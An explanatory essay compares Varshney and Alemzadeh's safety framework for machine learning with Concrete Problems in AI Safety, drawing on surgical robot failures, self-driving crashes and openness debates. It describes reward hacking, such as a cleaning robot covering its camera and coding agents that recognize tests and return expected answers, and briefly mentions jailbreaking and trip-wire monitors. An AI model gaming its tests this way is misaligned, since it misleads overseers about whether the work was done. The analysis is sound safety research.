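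In one reported case, an electronic part failed and a surgical robot stopped with an unrecoverable error. The surgeon took over by operating the camera by hand instead of switching techniques. The operation became very long and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also blame poor training and troubleshooting procedures, so having a capable person present was not enough.

The true number of events is probably higher. Hospitals' own studies found malfunctions in an average of 3% of operations, over six times the rate in the federal reports. The federal reports also rarely establish causes. Reporters attributed half of the deaths up to 2012 to the inherent risks of surgery and gave no cause for almost another third.

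Engineers can cause faults on purpose to find the dangerous ones before they reach a patient. Varshney and Alemzadeh count this as a procedural safeguard. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested RAVEN II, an open-source research robot, this way in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*. They listed ways its control could become unsafe, such as a mismatch between the software's state and the hardware's. They then inserted faults into the software 2,146 times, covering 45 scenarios, while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement.

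Most of the faults either had no visible effect or crashed or stopped the system before it could record an effect. Such a test also covers only the faults that engineers think of, much as a safety reserve covers only the scenarios on the developer's list. Later work moved the tests into simulation. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) describes 115 demonstrations on a virtual RAVEN II, some normal and some with deliberate errors in an instrument's position or grip.

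RAVEN II is also an example of safe fail on a scale of milliseconds. Its control software has one millisecond to calculate each movement, and in the 2015 experiments, one method of inserting faults caused short delays that were enough to make the instruments vibrate. The software sends a steady signal to a separate safety processor. If the software detects a motor command above the safe limit, it stops sending the signal, and the processor immediately triggers an emergency stop.

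But stopping a surgical robot can also be dangerous. The 2015 paper lists a robot becoming unresponsive during an operation as one of three main hazards, so an emergency stop is safe only if the surgical team is ready to continue without the robot.

### Self-driving cars

Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, in which the car switches to a backup system or returns control to the driver when it detects a failure or a prediction with low confidence. They also discuss the fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to brake for a truck that was unusually high, and white against a bright sky. They write that the truck driver died, but it was the Tesla's driver, as the headline of the news story they cite suggests: "Driver killed in self-driving car accident for first time".

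The correction matters because the person who died was the one meant to take over when the system failed. A driver who has to watch a car that nearly always drives well may not be ready when it doesn't. And if the software fails to detect a truck, it may have no low-confidence prediction to trigger an alert.

A driverless car cannot return control to a person inside it, so it has to stop safely by itself. If it does not detect a problem, the remaining protection is for people outside the car to restrict where it drives.

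If such a car drove into a freeway construction zone because its software did not recognize the barriers, a regulator could bar the company's cars from freeways. This procedural safeguard would be slow, since it would protect later passengers only after the first car had driven past the barriers.

### Guidance for users and openness to outsiders

Varshney names two procedural safeguards that he considers specific to machine learning. One is the design of the software that people use to build and test models. Many of these people are not specialists and can easily make a harmful mistake in choosing training data. For example, a personnel department that labels every current employee as "staying" will mislabel those who are about to resign. Good software could guide and warn users as they make such choices. Neither paper describes a particular interface or tests whether warnings prevent mistakes.

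The other safeguard is openness. If developers publish their code, outsiders can look for hazards in it. Varshney also recommends open data, which anyone can use and redistribute, because he says a model's behavior depends as much on its data as on its code.

The studies of surgical robots and language models give this argument some support. Alemzadeh and colleagues could count injuries because the government publishes its reports, and could insert faults into RAVEN II because its software is open. Kirichenko and colleagues could test the language model Tülu 3 at successive stages of training because its developers had released those versions. They found that the model abstained less often after the stage that rewards correct answers to checkable problems. An earlier stage had made it worse at noticing missing details, which a shortage of such examples in the published training data may explain.

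They could not do the same with OpenAI's o1. More reasoning effort had mixed effects on its abstention, and they noted that they could not see how the setting worked. Many developers now publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run it, while others offer access only through their own service. Artificial Analysis charts how hallucination varies with model size for open-weight models only. Open weights are still less than Varshney asked for, because they do not reveal the training data.

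Openness also has risks. Varshney mentions that published records could expose private information about people, but his papers do not discuss misuse. A model that predicts who will repay a solar panel loan is of little use to a criminal, but a general-purpose language model can help with many crimes, and its developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can at least cut off users it catches misusing the model.

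Outsiders can test a closed model without its weights, as Artificial Analysis does. It publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points, so anyone can check its results with the public questions. Such an audit can reveal that a model guesses too often. Auditors need much more from the developer to find out which stage of training made it guess, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with Tülu 3.

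## Which systems and failures does the framework cover, compared with Concrete Problems in AI Safety?

Varshney does not ask every developer to use human review, readable models and open data, all of which have drawbacks. In his first paper, he divides machine learning applications into two types. Type A applications support decisions that can profoundly affect people's lives, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Type B applications have low stakes and run at large scale, such as streaming services that decide every few seconds how much to compress a video, web portals that choose a top news story, and speech transcription. He recommends the four safety strategies for Type A and considers ordinary risk minimization enough for Type B.

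The types also differ in how much their developers know. A web portal can train on billions of clicks and test changes on millions of readers. A hospital may use a diagnostic model on only a few patients, who may not resemble those in the training set. Varshney finds that low stakes and plentiful data go together in practice, though he grants that there is no reason in principle why they should.

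Varshney and Alemzadeh replaced the two types with three classes. Cyber-physical systems, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, combine computation with physical parts. Decision sciences help people make important decisions, for example about parole. Data products automate information services, such as advertising, media recommendation and spam filtering. The first two classes roughly divide up Type A, and they are separated partly because their harms need different measurements. A loan application has few possible outcomes, and the bad ones are usually obvious. A surgical robot has far too many possible outcomes to list, so Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest using accident records to estimate how harmful those outcomes are.

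### Delayed and hypothetical harms

Varshney and Alemzadeh do not regard most data products as a safety issue. For example, an advertising system might leave someone with a worse life by showing them a lower-paying job instead of a higher-paying one, but Varshney and Alemzadeh call this consequence "delayed and only hypothetical".

Neither adjective fits well with their definition of harm, which depends on how severe an outcome is. A missed cancer may also take years to kill, and a low probability reduces the risk but not the severity of the outcome. Their own examples are hard to distinguish on this basis. IBM meant to use its resignation model to offer raises to employees who were likely to leave, and one whom the model overlooks may lose money much as the job seeker does. Yet they apply safety strategies to the resignation model and not to the advertisement.

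They also argue that data products involve little uncertainty because companies can test them on so many people. That is true of clicks, but it can fail for rare, serious harms. Suppose one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm each month, and a new ranking system raises this rate by 20%. If the company tries the system on a million users and compares them with a million others, it should expect 12 cases in the first group and 10 in the second, but chance alone typically makes such groups differ by four or five. The test will probably miss the effect, and it will certainly miss it if the company records only clicks. Among a billion users, the new system would cause 2,000 more cases a month.

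These numbers are invented, and evidence about the real ones is harder to find. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) list new forms of addiction to personalized content among the failures of AI systems, but they don't estimate how common these are. Most film recommendations may well be as harmless as Varshney and Alemzadeh assume. But Varshney and Alemzadeh are less dismissive of recommendation systems in their conclusion than when they exclude them. There they cite a European data protection law, which they expected to restrict both recommendation systems and credit scoring, as evidence that safety is becoming a legal duty.

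### One model, many uses

Both classifications work best when a developer knows what a model is for, but someone can ask the same chatbot to suggest a film and then to give the right dose of a drug. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) covers physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. It leaves out chatbots but acknowledges that their failure or misuse can also cause harm.

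The same language model can be a data product, a decision aid and part of a cyber-physical system. Developers have proposed general-purpose chat models for medical note-taking and consultation, and such models have confidently put nonexistent information into medical summaries. Researchers have also used language models to control robots and vehicles, where "jailbreaking", or wording a request so that it gets past a model's safeguards, can lead to physical harm, as the National Academies point out.

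A chatbot also combines vast training data with high stakes, a pairing that neither Type A nor Type B covers. That data may still contain almost nothing about a particular patient's combination of illnesses.

One answer is to classify each use of a model rather than the model itself. A transcription error that is harmless in a comedy's subtitles can be dangerous when a doctor is dictating a prescription. But a chatbot's developer cannot foresee every use. The developer can apply Type A precautions to every conversation, which is expensive, or try to detect when the stakes rise, using a model that can itself fail on unfamiliar cases.

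### Five problems with a cleaning robot

Five months after Varshney's first paper, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of safety problems organized by cause instead of application. The paper covers accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior arising from poor design. It pays particular attention to agents, which are systems that take a series of actions, and to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. Its running example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

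The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room may knock over a vase in its way, which is a negative side effect. If it is rewarded for seeing no messes, it may cover its camera. This is an example of reward hacking, or scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose. Amodei and colleagues stress that a wrong objective causes harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

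Sometimes the designer knows the right objective but doesn't have time to check it often. For a cleaning robot, the ideal reward might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight.

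Learning can go wrong even with the right objective. A cleaning robot may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways to mop, which is a failure of safe exploration. It may also learn to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then use them in an office, which is a case of distribution shift.

The paper proposes remedies but is open about their flaws. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward:

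$$\text{reward} - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the present state of the room, $s_t$, is from its original state, $s_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty also gives the robot a reason to undo changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the room with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is not always safe or even well defined, for instance when the robot is already carrying a heavy box.

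The problems match Varshney's framework unevenly:

| Problem | Closest part of the framework |
|---|---|
| Side effects | The observation that loss functions leave out human costs |
| Reward hacking | None |
| Scalable oversight | Human review of difficult cases, but without a way to economize on it |
| Safe exploration | Tests of surgical robots in simulation |
| Distribution shift | Training data from the wrong distribution |

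### Shared ground and separate interests

The framework and Concrete Problems in AI Safety overlap most on distribution shift. Amodei and colleagues worry about a classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for review. The same thing would happen to the patient whose blood level is far outside the training range.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* examines statistical remedies for differences between training data and data in use in more detail than Varshney does. One is to weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, where $p_0(x)$ and $p^*(x)$ measure how common its features $x$ are in training and in use. If a certain kind of patient makes up one in 1,000 of the training set but one in 10 at the new hospital, each such patient gets a weight of 100. A training set of 10,000 contains only ten of them, so a single wrong diagnosis among those ten moves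 the estimated error rate by one percentage point. The method also assumes that the same features still imply the same chance of disease. Developers can't test that assumption without diagnoses from the new hospital, so the method may fail without anyone noticing.

Varshney's framework and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would both have an uncertain system ask a person. Unlike a diagnostic model, an agent needs something safe to do while it waits. But besides predicting or declining to predict, an agent can also gather more information. The National Academies describe a car that cannot identify an object 100 meters ahead. It should slow down and move closer, which may let its cameras recognize the object. Gathering information this way reduces epistemic uncertainty more directly than any technique Varshney lists.

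The two approaches treat decisions about people differently. Varshney's framework includes fairness, as a limit on how unevenly harm may fall. Amodei and colleagues list fairness as a related problem, alongside privacy and security, but do not take it up. They also expect systems that only make recommendations, such as speech systems, to have limited potential for harm. Varshney put speech systems in Type B, but he would count a program that scores prisoners for a parole board as Type A, even though it also only makes recommendations. He has the better argument, because a board that nearly always follows the score has handed over much of the decision.

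Amodei and colleagues' own example of the wrong diagnosis supports the same conclusion. So does an example in the safety chapter of *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, in which medical software suggests an unsafe radiation treatment to a physician.

The two groups seem to have worked independently. *Concrete Problems* does not cite Varshney, and Varshney and Alemzadeh did not cite *Concrete Problems*, even in the version they published more than a year later. Both groups cite Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper on weighting training examples.

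### When the objective is wrong

Varshney's definition of safety can cover failures caused by a wrong objective, because it measures harm by how badly it affects people, regardless of the loss function. If a robot reliably floods an office because its objective doesn't penalize flooding, the expected harm is high and the robot is unsafe.

Varshney's strategies are less useful here because most of them deal with uncertainty. Suppose a cleaning robot incurs a loss of 1 for every mess it sees at the end of the day and 0.1 for every mess it cleans up, to account for the effort. An office has 20 messes. If the robot cleans them all, its loss is 2. If it covers its camera, its loss is 0. More training data will only make the robot more certain that covering the camera is the better plan.

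A safety margin does not detect this either, because it uses the same faulty loss for the robot's risk and for the lowest achievable risk. The robot with the covered camera has the lowest possible loss, 0, in every office. Its worst difference between the two risks is therefore 0, the safest possible score by this measure, while the robot that cleans has a difference of 2.

The reject option helps only when the system is uncertain, and the robot's system is not. An interpretable model might help if someone noticed that the reward depends on what the camera sees. Varshney's recommendation to elicit society's values and build them into the loss function addresses the cause, but it assumes that people can list what they value in advance. Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can anticipate every kind of damage a robot might do, such as breaking a vase.

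Coding agents have since provided real examples. Developers often reward an agent when its program passes tests, and some agents have learned to write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. A milder example is language models that guess because their tests give no credit for "I don't know."

The categories from safety engineering are broader than the machine learning techniques Varshney chose for them. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a robot should prefer not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. This resembles inherently safe design because it removes the hazard whatever the robot's objective is. They also suggest trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that an agent could exploit but shouldn't, with a monitor that stops the agent if it does. This would be a form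 of safe fail. The framework could therefore include protections against wrong objectives, but neither of Varshney's papers develops any for agents.

### Crashes, a lawsuit and a cancer adviser

Raji and Dobbe object that theoretical lists of problems miss much of what goes wrong in practice. They compared three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* with real cases.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of safe exploration with companies that test self-driving cars on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the 2016 Tesla crash, investigators found that the driver relied too heavily on the automation and that the car had no effective way to check that he was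 paying attention. Raji and Dobbe conclude that people's failure to engage with the safety features mattered more than how those features worked.

They may play down the technical faults too much. In the National Academies' account of the Uber crash, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, which delayed the braking. The accident required both the software's errors and a backup driver who was not watching.

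Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. Netflix gave contestants customers' viewing records, and a class action lawsuit accused it of exposing private information. Raji and Dobbe use the case to argue that harm may come from a company's priorities rather than an oversight by a well-meaning designer. Such harm is hard to fit into *Concrete Problems*, which defines accidents as unintended. It fits Varshney's definition of harm better because that definition does not mention intentions, although it doesn't specify whose wishes determine that an outcome is unwanted. The case is also a reason not to exclude data products, because exposing someone's viewing history can hurt them immediately.

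The example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept Watson from using patient records, so it was trained on guidelines and journal articles instead. Regulators had results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, when they approved a drug for tumors with a certain mutation. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four patients were too few to change Watson's recommendations. It is usually good for a learning algorithm not to change on so little data, but here it left Watson behind the doctors, who could take account of why the drug worked.

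The three sets of hand-picked cases show a gap in both frameworks, but they can't show how often organizational failures outweigh technical ones. Varshney's general category of procedural safeguards includes audits and training, which Uber needed. But the two safeguards he singles out for machine learning, software design and openness, would not have made Uber's managers check on their operators.

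### Later use of the definition

Raji and Dobbe cite Varshney's 2016 paper in their introduction as one of several attempts to describe AI safety risks. They then test the categories from *Concrete Problems*, which they call commonly cited, and don't use Varshney's definition.

The National Academies cover almost the same subject as Varshney but define safety differently, adapting their definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. Risk depends on how frequent and how severe a harm is, and a system is safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. This definition, unlike Varshney's, does not include reducing epistemic uncertainty. It also limits harm to physical damage to people, property or the environment, which excludes unfair loans. Unlike Varshney and Alemzadeh, the National Academies say the concerns they leave out may still deserve urgent attention.

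The National Academies find that machine learning falls short of safety standards because its statistical assumptions discount rare events, much as Varshney had argued. They note that the best image classifier is 97% accurate on a standard test, while safety-critical systems are commonly allowed only one error in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times too high. Six detectors that each missed 3% of objects would together meet the requirement if their errors were independent, but fog can make several sensors fail at once.

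The research agenda of the National Academies also supplies something that Varshney's safety reserves lack, an absolute limit on harm. It proposes dividing a task into scenarios and measuring how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then train a model to keep its risk tolerable however common each scenario turns out to be, within some range. If $H(h,s)$ is the expected harm from model $h$ in scenario $s$, $p(s)$ is the scenario's probability, $P$ is the range of probability distributions and $\tau$ is the tolerable risk, the condition is

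$$\max_{p \in P} \sum_s p(s)\, H(h,s) \le \tau$$

The agenda is as strict as Varshney about causation. It aims to guarantee that every relationship a safety-critical model learns has a causal basis, despite evidence that models restricted to causal relationships often predict worse in new settings.

Others have also drawn directly on safety engineering. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws seven lessons for AI from experience with software in safety-critical fields. CMU advises developers to treat every model as an unreliable component and to make the whole system safe around it. The distinction between safety-critical and lower-stakes uses of machine learning also appears elsewhere, for example in the New Lines Institute's policy report *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*. But these shared ideas are not evidence of Varshney's influence. The National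 Academies' main finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers still have different methods and cultures and hardly interact.

Varshney has since widened the framework. His 2022 book, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, treats safety as one topic among several and has a chapter on value alignment, which means finding out what people want from a system. That chapter comes closer to the problem of wrong objectives. In 2024, he and colleagues at IBM released Granite Guardian, a family of models that screen a language model's prompts and responses for harmful content. They help safeguard chatbots, a kind of information service that his 2017 classification would mostly have left out.
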